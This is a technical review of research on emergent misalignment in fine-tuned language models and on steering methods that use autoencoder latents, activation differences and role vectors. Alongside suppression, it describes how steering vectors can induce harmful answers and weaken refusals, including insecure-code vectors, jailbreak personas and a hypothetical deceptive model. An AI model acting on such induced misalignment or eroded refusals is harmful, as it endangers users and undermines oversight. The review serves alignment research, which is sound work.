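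### Choosing latents by attribution

Ranking latents by activation change requires a second, closely related model, and can miss latents that cause the behaviour without having changed much. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimate how much each latent contributed to a particular answer.

Suppose a misaligned model sometimes gives a harmful answer C to a prompt. Let a be its activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a wide range of prompts, and d the latent's decoder vector. An exact test would replace the part of a along d with its average value and measure the increase in L, the model's prediction loss on C:

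ΔL = L(a·d replaced by ā·d) − L(a·d)

A positive result means the replacement makes C less likely, so the latent had raised the probability of that answer. But this test requires a separate run of the model for each latent, which takes too much compute for two million latents.

A first-order approximation avoids those runs. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to the activation, so that g·d is the slope of the loss along the latent's direction. Replacing a·d with ā·d moves the activation by −((a − ā)·d) along that direction. Multiplying the slope by this distance gives

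ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Once g is known, scoring another latent takes only a few multiplications. Suppose latent A is 2 above its average and has a slope of −0.5, while latent B is 4 above its average and has a slope of −0.05. A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2. Ranking the latents only by distance from their averages would put B first, even though removing A should reduce the likelihood of the harmful answer much more than removing B.

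Some latents make any answer to the prompt more likely, harmful or not. To cancel their contribution, Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculate the same score for a harmless answer C′ to the same prompt and subtract it. The table adds invented slopes for the harmless answer.

| Latent | Above average by | Slope, harmful answer | Score, harmful answer | Slope, harmless answer | Score, harmless answer | Difference |
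|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 4 | −0.05 | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |

Latent B might represent the medical topic, which makes both answers more likely, and it drops out. Because both answers follow the same prompt, a and ā are the same for both, and the difference simplifies to

−((g_C − g_C′)·d)((a − ā)·d)

Unlike a difference of mean activations on the prompt, this score can separate harmful from harmless answers to the same prompt, because the gradients differ even though the prompt's activations are identical. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of answers.

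The approximation is poor if the gradient changes much between a·d and ā·d. On the flat part of an S-shaped curve, for example, the gradient is close to zero even though a large move could change the answer. The formula also leaves out the encoder and uses the activation's projection on d in place of the latent's activation.

Attribution suits suppression because it estimates the effect of removing a latent that is already active. Ranking by gradient alone would favour latents that could make the harmful answer more likely, even if they weren't active on the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers the model itself produced, since the aim is to find what caused them.

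### Two case studies and the provocative latent

The first case used 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers sampled from a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, a form of sycophancy.

In both cases, they compared the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference to the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They subtracted each latent from the misaligned model and added it to the aligned model. In the first case, GPT-5 graded the answers for misalignment.

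Attribution found more latents that suppressed the behaviour, and more that induced it, than activation change did, and its latents had a larger average effect. This held for both misalignment and undesirable validation, so there is direct evidence that the method finds latents that suppress each of them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing find the advantage unsurprising because attribution, unlike activation change, estimates causal influence. They expect a larger advantage after broader fine-tuning, which changes many latents irrelevant to the problem.

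Attribution also uses more information than the activation ranking in this comparison. Attribution uses answers already sorted into good and bad, while the activation ranking uses the same prompts for two models without sorting the answers.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both cases. Its decoder vector is closely associated with words like "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on long political arguments and emotionally charged commentary. Steering towards it makes answers aggressive and inflammatory, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent tested in each case.

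Malice and excessive validation can both replace an assistant's measured tone with an extreme, emphatic one. Pan and colleagues suspected that a similar shared tone explained the overlap between their persona contrasts. If the provocative latent represents this emphatic tone, subtracting it might reduce both traits but also weaken legitimate political argument. A limit on incoherence would not detect that loss, since a bland essay can still be coherent.

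### Replications on open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They used published autoencoders with about 131,000 or 262,000 latents. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security data, the models gave misaligned answers between 16.7% and 35.0% of the time. They measured how much each latent's activation rose relative to a model fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, rather than the original model, so that changes caused by the subject matter would cancel out.

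About 30 latents per model were chosen from the 200 whose activation rose most in each field and the 200 whose activation fell most. The choice was based on descriptions, written by language models, that mentioned jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes. Of the 126 chosen latents, 25 induced coherent misalignment when added to an aligned model. As in GPT-4o, a latent's rank by activation change did not predict its steering effect.

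Choosing latents by reading their descriptions worked better than choosing them at random. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 random latents from the same pool of strongly shifted ones. The highest coherent misalignment rate that each latent could induce averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random latents, depending on the model, and between 2.22% and 4.63% for the chosen ones.

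They then subtracted the successful inducers from the misaligned models. The table gives the misalignment rate before and after subtraction for seven of these inducers, along with the highest rate each induced in an aligned model.

| Model | Latent | Rate induced | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% → 5.4% | 25.4% → 16.3% | 27.1% → 6.3% |
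| Gemma 3 27B | AI colonization briefing | 4.4% | 35.0% → 4.2% | 25.4% → 8.8% | 27.1% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 35.9% | 27.5% → 0.4% | 16.7% → 0.4% | 18.8% → 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% → 11.7% | 16.7% → 14.6% | 18.8% → 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% → 2.9% | 23.8% → 2.1% | 27.1% → 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 25.4% → 4.2% | 21.3% → 17.9% | 26.7% → 14.6% |
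| Qwen2.5 7B | Exaggerated sarcastic praise | 10.4% | 25.4% → 4.2% | 21.3% → 5.0% | 26.7% → 11.7% |

The two Gemma 2 latents induce misalignment about equally, but subtracting one almost eliminates it in the fine-tuned models, while subtracting the other leaves much of it. In Gemma 3, the AI colonization latent induces very little misalignment, yet suppresses it more than the jailbreak persona does in two of the three fields. A filter that keeps only the latents that induce the most misalignment would probably discard it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the latent matches the mechanism behind the model's misalignment.

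The suppression figures are somewhat favourable to the method because each is the lowest misalignment rate at any tested strength that met the coherence limit. Each rate also comes from only eight questions with 30 answers apiece, so 0.4% is one misaligned answer in 240. If a misaligned model already exceeded 10% incoherence, Vetter and colleagues allowed incoherence near its starting level. In the Llama security model, misalignment fell to 8.3% while incoherence rose from 17.9% to 22.9%. For Qwen's medical model, they also report a starting misalignment rate of 20.7% elsewhere, which would make the reduction slightly smaller.

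The random-latent test measured only induction. Subtracting random latents at similar strength might also reduce misalignment, so some of the suppression could be due to general disruption. Disruption is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the results differed greatly between latents in the same model.

Fine-tuning also lowers some latents, and OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that adding some of these back can restore the assistant.

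### The web text behind the latents

Vetter and colleagues ran the models on one million web documents to find out what kinds of text might have produced these latents. The documents came from an open pre-training collection, which they substituted for the models' training data because that data isn't public. For 23 latents that induced misalignment, they examined the 1,000 documents with the highest average activation.

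Many of the documents described villains, manipulation or coercive control, often on fan sites or in blogs and opinion pieces. Documents for the sarcasm latents shared little except an ironic or mocking tone. For some latents, no topic made up more than 10% of the top documents. A latent that helps suppress misalignment may therefore represent a style also found in harmless satire, and subtracting it could damage that style too.

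Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned. After removing web clutter and adding a suitable prompt to each document, Vetter and colleagues got at most 4.6% misaligned answers, with 32.1% incoherence. They had GPT-4o-mini write question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on these pairs produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with 9.6% incoherence, while training it on pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers.

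The documents' content therefore contributes to misalignment, but the question-and-answer format or the wording of the model-written answers also matters. Vetter and colleagues could not separate the effect of the format from that of the wording. Their results also do not prove that such documents created the latents during pre-training, because the team found the documents by searching for text that activates existing latents.

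### Missing latents and the cost of finding them

A trait may have no latent of its own, because the autoencoder is trained for compact reconstruction, not to match the categories in a judge's rubric. In GPT-4o, the most effective latents represent a toxic character, several forms of sarcasm and various kinds of storytelling, which only partly overlap with malicious intent. Subtracting several latents at once might cover more of the trait, and Wang and colleagues note that earlier steering work seems to have had the most success with mixtures of latents. But each added latent has its own strength to tune and may cause side effects.

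The latents also depend on the autoencoder's training text and on how many latents it has. In preliminary experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, autoencoders trained on pre-training text yielded substantially fewer misalignment latents than those trained on chats. Wang and colleagues used only pre-training text and still found effective latents, but their autoencoder had 2.1 million latents. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses an autoencoder with only 256, trained in a few seconds on a small sample. An autoencoder that small is unlikely to separate a toxic persona from sarcastic advice and understatement.

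Three of Vetter and colleagues' four successful Llama latents, and one from Qwen, had already appeared in earlier work that used a different selection method. But both used the same autoencoders for those models, so the overlap shows only that different methods can find the same latents in the same autoencoder. An existing autoencoder may also lack latents for concepts that fine-tuning creates. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders, which learn latents jointly from two models.

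The search takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues' procedure requires 1,000 steering runs at one strength, then 600 more to test the 40 finalists at 15 strengths each. In Vetter and colleagues' work, a run with 240 judged answers took 40 to 90 minutes on the smaller models and three to five hours on Gemma 3 27B. At those speeds, 1,600 runs would take roughly 1,070 to 2,400 hours on a small model and 4,800 to 8,000 on the large one. Vetter and colleagues could not search systematically across layers, so they may have missed useful latents in other layers.

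Initial ranking by attribution takes much less compute, but the best candidates still need steering tests, and the one that performs best out of hundreds of latents needs a further test on new questions.

Wang and colleagues still prefer SAEs for this problem. They found that the latents immediately suggested hypotheses to test, that the same relevant latents appeared across different fine-tunes, and that they made faster progress than with simpler methods. A latent for a toxic persona or a sarcastic adviser is also easier to investigate than an unnamed difference between average activations, because an experimenter can read the text that activates it. These are good reasons to use an autoencoder to diagnose what changed, but weaker reasons to expect its latents to suppress a trait better than other directions.

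Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could detect it with a model grader, and had versions of the model from before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. The misaligned latents were therefore likely to be among those that changed most, which may not be true for a subtle trait acquired during months of varied training.

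## Directions from the difference between a model and its misaligned fine-tune

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with its misaligned fine-tunes one autoencoder latent at a time. An experimenter can also skip the autoencoder and subtract one model's activations from the other's. The resulting vector contains every average change at the chosen layer, including decreases, which matter too because OpenAI found that misaligning fine-tuning lowers some latents that help keep a model aligned.

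A direction taken from the misaligned model also avoids relying on role-play, and there is some evidence that trained malice behaves differently from prompted malice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 chat prompts was from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, at the best layer for each. In a related test on four models, they instructed the original models to be evil, and the correlation averaged only −0.08. But the correlations in that test ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in Olmo-3.1-32B the prompted and fine-tuned models showed practically the same pattern.

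### Two models on one text, or one model on two texts

For the fine-tuning difference, the original and fine-tuned models read identical text. Let h_O and h_F be their activations at the same layer. Then

v = average over prompts x of [ average over tokens t of ( h_F(x, t) − h_O(x, t) ) ]

Averaging within each prompt first stops long prompts from dominating. Neither model has to write anything, and nobody has to label the text.

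A contrast inside the misaligned model uses one model and two texts. Haseeb and Tahir, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compute it as

w = average over prompts i of [ ā_F(misaligned answer to i) − ā_F(aligned answer to i) ]

where ā_F is the fine-tuned model's average activation over the tokens of an answer. This version needs no original model, but someone has to sort the answers.

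If fine-tuning on medical advice gives every answer a slight medical slant, the slant stays in v but cancels in w, because misaligned and aligned answers share it. A general disposition to do harm could also cancel in w if it is present in every answer but shows only in some by chance. But w also includes textual differences between the two sets of answers, such as tone and length. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may encode content or style.

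Pairing the answers by prompt is important for w. Li and colleagues found more malice on prompts that resemble the training data, so if an experimenter pools a medical fine-tune's harmful answers and compares them with its harmless ones, the harmful side will probably contain more medical questions. The contrast would then again reflect the subject of the questions as well as the harmfulness of the answers.

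The choice of text may matter less for v. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports moderate to high overlap between the differences on fine-tuning prompts and those on evaluation prompts.

Subtracting v from the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer exactly restores the original model's average activation on the text used to compute v. Activations for individual tokens can still differ greatly from the original model's, because every token gets the same correction and the altered weights in later layers remain in effect.

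Subtracting the difference at several layers at once can overcorrect. The residual stream carries a change at layer 22 on to layers 23, 24 and 25, so the difference at layer 25 already includes much of the difference at layer 22. An experimenter who subtracts the full difference at each of the four layers can therefore subtract the part from layer 22 four times.

### Subject and format in the difference

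Fine-tuning on bad medical advice teaches a model to be harmful, but also to expect medical questions and to answer in the style of the training data. The fine-tuning difference includes all of these changes. In October 2025, Minder and colleagues showed that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in activation differences. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* recounts that adding those differences to a model's activations produces text related to the subject of the fine-tuning.

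Suppose activations had three dimensions, for misalignment, medicine and finance. A medical fine-tune might differ from the original model by (2, 1, 0) and a financial one by (2, 0, 1). Each difference has a cosine similarity of 2/√5 = 0.89 with the misalignment axis. Their average, (2, 0.5, 0.5), has a similarity of 0.94. Averaging leaves the misalignment component at 2 because both differences contain it, but halves each subject component because only one difference does.

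The two differences have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although each contains a subject that the other lacks. If an experimenter subtracts the financial difference from the medical model, the remaining shift is (2, 1, 0) − (2, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1). This removes the misalignment but leaves the medical slant and shifts the model away from finance, which could make it worse at answering questions about money.

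Averaging over more fine-tunes reduces only the components that differ between them. The standard medical, financial and sports data sets all consist of requests for advice followed by answers. We can represent this shared format with a fourth dimension, to which every fine-tune adds 1. The table shows the cosine similarity between the average difference and the misalignment axis when each fine-tune has a different subject.

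| Number of fine-tunes | Subjects differ, no shared format | Subjects differ, shared format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.89 |

When the fine-tunes share a format, their average never rises above 0.89, however many are used. To remove the format, the experimenter needs a fine-tune that shares it but isn't misaligned. If a model trained on good medical advice differs from the original by (0, 1, 0, 1), subtracting this from the bad-advice difference (2, 1, 0, 1) leaves (2, 0, 0, 0). Vetter and colleagues used this kind of control when they ranked latents. The subtraction also removes any general effect of fine-tuning, but it removes the subject and format completely only if good and bad data shift them by the same amount.

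Averaging can also fail when the fine-tunes don't share a misalignment direction. The average of two unrelated directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it may work poorly on both models. If one is longer, the average lies closer to it, so the fine-tune that changed the model most has the most influence unless the experimenter rescales the vectors first.

### Inducing harm with insecure-code vectors

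In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the requests from these examples, without the answers, and computed the fine-tuning difference at each layer. They added three times this difference to the original model at layers 22 to 25 of 64, but only while the model read a prompt and wrote the first three tokens of its answer.

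Cao and colleagues tested the steered model on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts), and counted only answers that were both harmful and coherent. The original model gave no such answers on either set. The fine-tuned model gave them for 19.81% of StrongREJECT prompts and 28.67% of HEx-PHI prompts, and the steered original model for 23.32% and 35.33%. These results are evidence that adding the vector induces harmful behavior. Cao and colleagues did not test whether subtracting it from the misaligned model reduces that behavior.

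The table gives the StrongREJECT results for all six models. Each model's vector comes from its own insecure-code fine-tune, and the strength is always three.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
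| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from, but their steering adds a larger shift than fine-tuning caused. They add three times the average fine-tuning shift at each of several consecutive layers, and the residual stream carries each addition forward. If the layers in between passed these additions on unchanged, the activation at layer 25 of Qwen3.5-27B would have moved by roughly twelve times the shift that fine-tuning caused there.

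The Gemma and Llama fine-tunes gave fewer harmful answers on StrongREJECT than the original models, yet the vectors derived from them induced many. The vectors may amplify a weak tendency that the fine-tunes rarely show. Alternatively, strong steering may disrupt refusals, and Cao and colleagues cite a finding that random vectors can do this. They don't report testing random vectors of equal length in these experiments, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

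Cao and colleagues' closest control is a vector from a model fine-tuned on secure code. It produced no harmful answers in Qwen3.5-27B at the same layers and strength as the insecure-code vector, and nearly all answers stayed coherent. However, they didn't match the two vectors' lengths, and a shorter vector would have less effect regardless of its direction.

The secure-code fine-tune gave harmful answers to 9.90% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 15.00% of the HEx-PHI prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore made the model more compliant, so these tests measure both a loss of refusals and emergent misalignment.

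Steering with the insecure-code vector also added some unnecessary programming content to harmful answers. GPT-4.1 rated the amount of this content in each harmful answer from 0 to 100. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average on StrongREJECT was 40.32 for the fine-tuned model and 11.44 for the steered one, and on HEx-PHI the averages were 27.03 and 14.54. Steering transferred less of the code than of the harm, in this model and the other five, which Cao and colleagues point out makes the harmful answers more usable. The ratings cover only harmful answers, so the fine-tuned and steered averages come from different sets of answers and don't measure how often unnecessary programming content appears in harmless ones.

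### Strength, layer and training length

When Cao and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B at layers 0 to 15, measured harm rose and then fell as the steering got stronger. Harmful, coherent answers made up 0.32% of the total at strength 1, 8.63% at 2, 37.38% at 2.5, 12.78% at 3 and 0% at 5. Strength 1 adds each layer's average shift at its natural size. Because it produced almost no such answers, the average shift in the early layers can't by itself account for the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

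The reported rate of harmful answers falls at high strength because it counts every incoherent answer as harmless. Only 63 of the 313 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only 4 at strength 5. Of the 63 coherent answers at strength 3, 40 (63%) were harmful.

The layer results are harder to interpret. On StrongREJECT, steering at layers 22 to 25 induced harm in 33.55% of answers, layers 21 to 24 in 14.38%, layers 19 to 23 in 10.22%, and layers 24 and 25 in only 0.32%. Cao and colleagues infer that steering in higher layers doesn't induce misalignment, but layers 24 and 25 are also part of the group with the highest rate. Steering at two layers also gives a smaller total push than steering at four. The rate for layers 22 to 25 is uncertain too, since the main comparison gives 23.32% for what appears to be the same setting.

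Vectors from models trained for three epochs (passes through the data) induced more harm than vectors from models trained for one. Longer training may not be the reason, because the three-epoch models also had twice the learning rate. For Qwen3.5-27B, the steering strength differed too (9 for the one-epoch vector and 3 for the three-epoch vector). Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate training length.

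Cao and colleagues also tested whether the harm depends on only a few dimensions of the vector. They projected the differences onto a small number of dimensions and rescaled the result to its original length. Steering with one dimension induced no harmful answers. The rate of harmful answers was 13.42% with ten dimensions and 13.10% with fifteen. They conclude that a small subspace holds the dominant harmful direction. But these rates are well below those for the full vector, so fifteen dimensions still leave out much of what makes it effective.

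### Subtracting the shift from a misaligned model

Far fewer experiments test suppression. The vision-language experiment described in the first section found only a moderate reduction in misalignment.

An informal experiment from 2026 compared original and fine-tuned models as they played dozens of roles. For each role, it subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. The average of these differences captured most of the change across roles. Steering against this average shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen models but failed in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the difference between aligned and misaligned activations.

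This is direct, though preliminary, evidence of suppression in Qwen. A large shift alone proves little, because a control fine-tune that stayed aligned shifted too. Each model also wrote its own role-played answers, so the vector mixes changes in the text with changes in how the model represents the same text.

Haseeb and Tahir provide more detailed evidence from a related intervention. They ran the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct alongside each of three misaligned fine-tunes. They replaced the outputs of five attention heads in the fine-tuned model with the original's outputs at every token. This amounts to subtracting the exact difference between the two models' outputs at each token, instead of one average difference for all tokens.

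They inserted the fine-tuned model's head outputs into the original model and chose the heads that moved its activation furthest along w, the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers. For comparison, they replaced ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No replacement | Five chosen heads | Five random heads, average |
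|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Changing five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but only about two fifths in the medical one. The number of coherent answers rose in all three models, so incoherence can't explain the improvement. Each misalignment rate comes from only nine prompts with 16 answers each. The check for side effects used only 30 mathematics questions, and the number answered correctly changed by at most one.

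These results show that part of the fine-tuning difference causes the misalignment and that removing that part can reduce it, but not how well a fixed vector would work, since the exact replacement changes with each token.

Removing a fixed direction found within the misaligned model also reduced misaligned answers in one test. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, computed a direction from the contrast between its misaligned and aligned answers, and removed it at layer 32. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.48% to 1.30%. The starting rate was low. The measure also counts only coherent answers as misaligned, so a loss of coherence could account for some of the fall.

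### Whether misaligned models share one direction

If all misaligned models shifted along the same direction, one vector could counter the misalignment in all of them. Soligo and colleagues argued for this kind of convergence in 2025. Li and colleagues report that directions from models with different training data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

Nadaf found that three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, shifted the model's activations in much the same direction. His index of how far the shifts share one direction was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random weight changes, and it stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across all 24 layers he measured. Financial training also increased the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions, and medical training did the same for financial questions, though by much less.

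These three data sets share the advice format, which could produce some of the agreement. Li and colleagues tested this by rewriting data in another format. For example, they turned false advice about blood donation into code that applies the same false rule. They also used a data set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, in which the assistant might say it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. They computed a contrast inside each misaligned model and compared the contrasts separately for Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B.

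| Model | Training data | Same subject | Same or similar format | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | No | Yes | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | Yes | No | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | No | No | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | No | No | −0.04 |
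| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | No | No | −0.12 |

Directions were more similar when the fine-tuning datasets shared a format than when they shared a subject. The high similarity among advice models is therefore weak evidence for a universal misalignment direction. Averaging medical, financial and sports vectors would not remove the effect of format, one of the main sources of variation.

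However, noise may explain part of the low similarity. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average across the tested models and data sets. A contrast averaged over fewer misaligned answers is less precise, and imprecise vectors are less similar even when the underlying directions match.

Hunter found even less agreement in a draft study of six Llama-3.1-8B fine-tunes, whose directions formed three pairs. The directions from two medical models by different researchers had a cosine similarity of 0.85, those from the financial and sports models 0.75, and those from the models trained on profanity and on malicious answers 0.41. Similarities between directions from different pairs were near zero or negative, such as −0.24 between one medical model and the profanity model.

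This conflicts with the close agreement Nadaf found between medical, financial and sports models. The difference could come from the model family. It could also come from the choice of layer, because Hunter took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and these layers varied slightly. Vectors from different layers can point in different directions even when they have the same effect. The draft is also inconsistent about its conclusion, describing a dominant shared component in its introduction but arguing for independent mechanisms in its results.

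Models may also use the same components without having the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three fine-tunes, and three heads appeared in the top five every time. Copying those three heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another restored on average 59% to 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. They measured this preference on fixed answers, all written by the medical model, so the result isn't evidence about what the models would write themselves. All three models were fine-tuned on advice data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on insecure code would use the same heads.

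### Why not use the original model?

Computing a fine-tuning difference requires the original model. Anyone who has the original could use it instead of the misaligned copy, which would remove all the acquired misalignment without any damage from steering. This is especially clear with Haseeb and Tahir's replacement, which requires running the original model beside the misaligned one for every token.

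One reason to steer a fine-tuned model instead of going back to the original is that it may have learned something worth keeping. For example, a company might train a model on thousands of medical records and then discover that some contained dangerous advice. But subtracting the fine-tuning difference may remove some of the medical skill along with the misalignment, because the difference contains the useful training too. The company would also have to compare steering with retraining on corrected data, which worked well for Wang and colleagues with only about 120 examples.

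Subtracting the difference between a model and its misaligned fine-tune can be useful when no clean version of the model exists. Suppose a developer suspects that a model became deceptive during months of varied training. A version from before the problem would lack most of the model's abilities, and the difference between the two versions would contain everything the model had learned since. The developer could instead fine-tune the suspect model to be more deceptive, compute the difference between the worse copy and the suspect model, and subtract it from the suspect model. Going back to the model from before this fine-tuning would not help, because that is the suspect model itself.

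This plan works only if the direction derived from the deliberate misalignment also suppresses the misalignment that was already there. The relevant tests measure how well a direction from one misaligned model works in another, and the few that have been done gave conflicting results.

In the most encouraging result, Soligo and colleagues used a single direction from one fine-tune of Qwen2.5 to suppress misaligned behaviour in other fine-tunes with different training configurations (*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). This shows that a direction can transfer between fine-tunes within one model family.

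Li and colleagues tested transfer across data formats and got the opposite result. They took the direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code and removed it from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the medical model's own direction had lowered them to 1.30%. Both directions came from contrasts within a misaligned model, so the experiment doesn't directly test the fine-tuning difference, but it gives good reason not to assume that one vector will work everywhere.

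The increase is surprising because the two directions have a cosine similarity near zero. If Li and colleagues removed the direction by ordinary projection, its sign can't be the cause, because projecting out v is the same as projecting out −v. The medical model's good behavior may depend on part of the insecure-code direction, such as a component that separates code from conversation. Alternatively, removing any direction of comparable importance might have weakened the model's safeguards. Removing random directions, or the direction from a secure-code fine-tune, could help distinguish these explanations.

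Hunter tested transfer by adding vectors. The profanity and malice vectors were 57% to 64% effective in the financial, sports and medical models, while vectors from those models were only 12% to 15% effective in the profanity and malice models. The directions were nearly unrelated by cosine similarity, which was again a poor guide to the effect of steering. These figures measure how well the vectors induce misaligned behavior, not how well they suppress it. A vector that makes a medical model more abusive may do nothing to stop its dangerous advice.

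A useful transfer test would leave out one kind of misaligned model at a time. The experimenter would average the other models' differences, subtract that average from the model left out, and compare the result with subtracting the model's own difference. The test would be easy if it left out the sports model and kept the medical and financial ones, since all three share a format. Leaving out the only model trained on code would be much closer to the problem developers face, because a developer who doesn't know what made a model deceptive can't choose training data to match it.

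## Adding a wanted character instead of subtracting an unwanted one

Most of the directions so far come from examples of the trait the experimenter wants to remove. An experimenter can instead compute a direction for a character the model should have, such as a sceptic or an ordinary helpful assistant, and add it. This doesn't require malicious or sycophantic answers, or a misaligned copy of the model.

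A direction for a wanted character is a separate source only if its data leaves out the unwanted trait. Otherwise only the sign changes, since subtracting "malicious minus harmless" is the same as adding "harmless minus malicious". In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster and colleagues add directions for honesty and compassion, but the data for both include the unwanted behaviour. Adding the compassion direction to a model instructed to be dismissive raised the judge's compassion rating to roughly 71 to 78 out of 100.

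Characters may be good steering targets. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that character archetypes and matters of style reached the highest scores at modest steering strengths, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and faded earlier. But this is evidence about inducing characters, not about suppressing unwanted traits, and a model that sounds like a sceptic may still agree with its user.

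### Role vectors and the assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 275 roles, from consultant and editor to ghost and leviathan, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They adapted the persona-vector method, using five system prompts for each role and one shared set of 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still calling itself an AI, or ignored it. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that ignored the role and averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for full and partial role-play. They kept only averages based on at least ten answers.

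For comparison, the model also answered the questions as itself, with a neutral system prompt or none. If r is the average for a role and a₀ the average for the default assistant, the direction towards the role is

v_role = (r − a₀) / |r − a₀|

The assistant axis points the opposite way and pools the roles that the model fully took on:

v_assistant = a₀ − (average of r over all roles)

Pooling the roles cancels much of what is specific to individual roles, such as a pirate or a poet. It leaves what they share, which includes obeying an instruction to play someone.

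The axis is also close to the main way the roles differ from one another. At the middle layer of every model, the first principal component of the role vectors has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis. The default assistant lies near one end of that component, but well inside the range of roles on the next nine. In Qwen, the traits "transparent" and "grounded" point towards the assistant, while "enigmatic" and "dramatic" point away from it.

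Lu and colleagues tested suppression with 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful character. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of answers were harmful, depending on the model. Adding the assistant axis reduced this share significantly, and refusals rose only slightly in some models. Usually the model still answered but gave harmless advice. For example, Llama playing a violent eco-extremist recommended boycotts of polluting businesses instead of the vandalism and cyber attacks it had recommended without steering. These characters all came from prompts, so the test doesn't show that the axis suppresses misalignment acquired in training.

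### Using sceptical roles against sycophancy

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar and colleagues used three published role vectors (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They compared these with a sycophancy vector that they built by contrastive activation addition from about 2,000 labelled pairs.

Their benchmark has 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. Every question appears with the answers in both orders, because Gemma strongly prefers option A. The sycophancy score is

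s = log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer)

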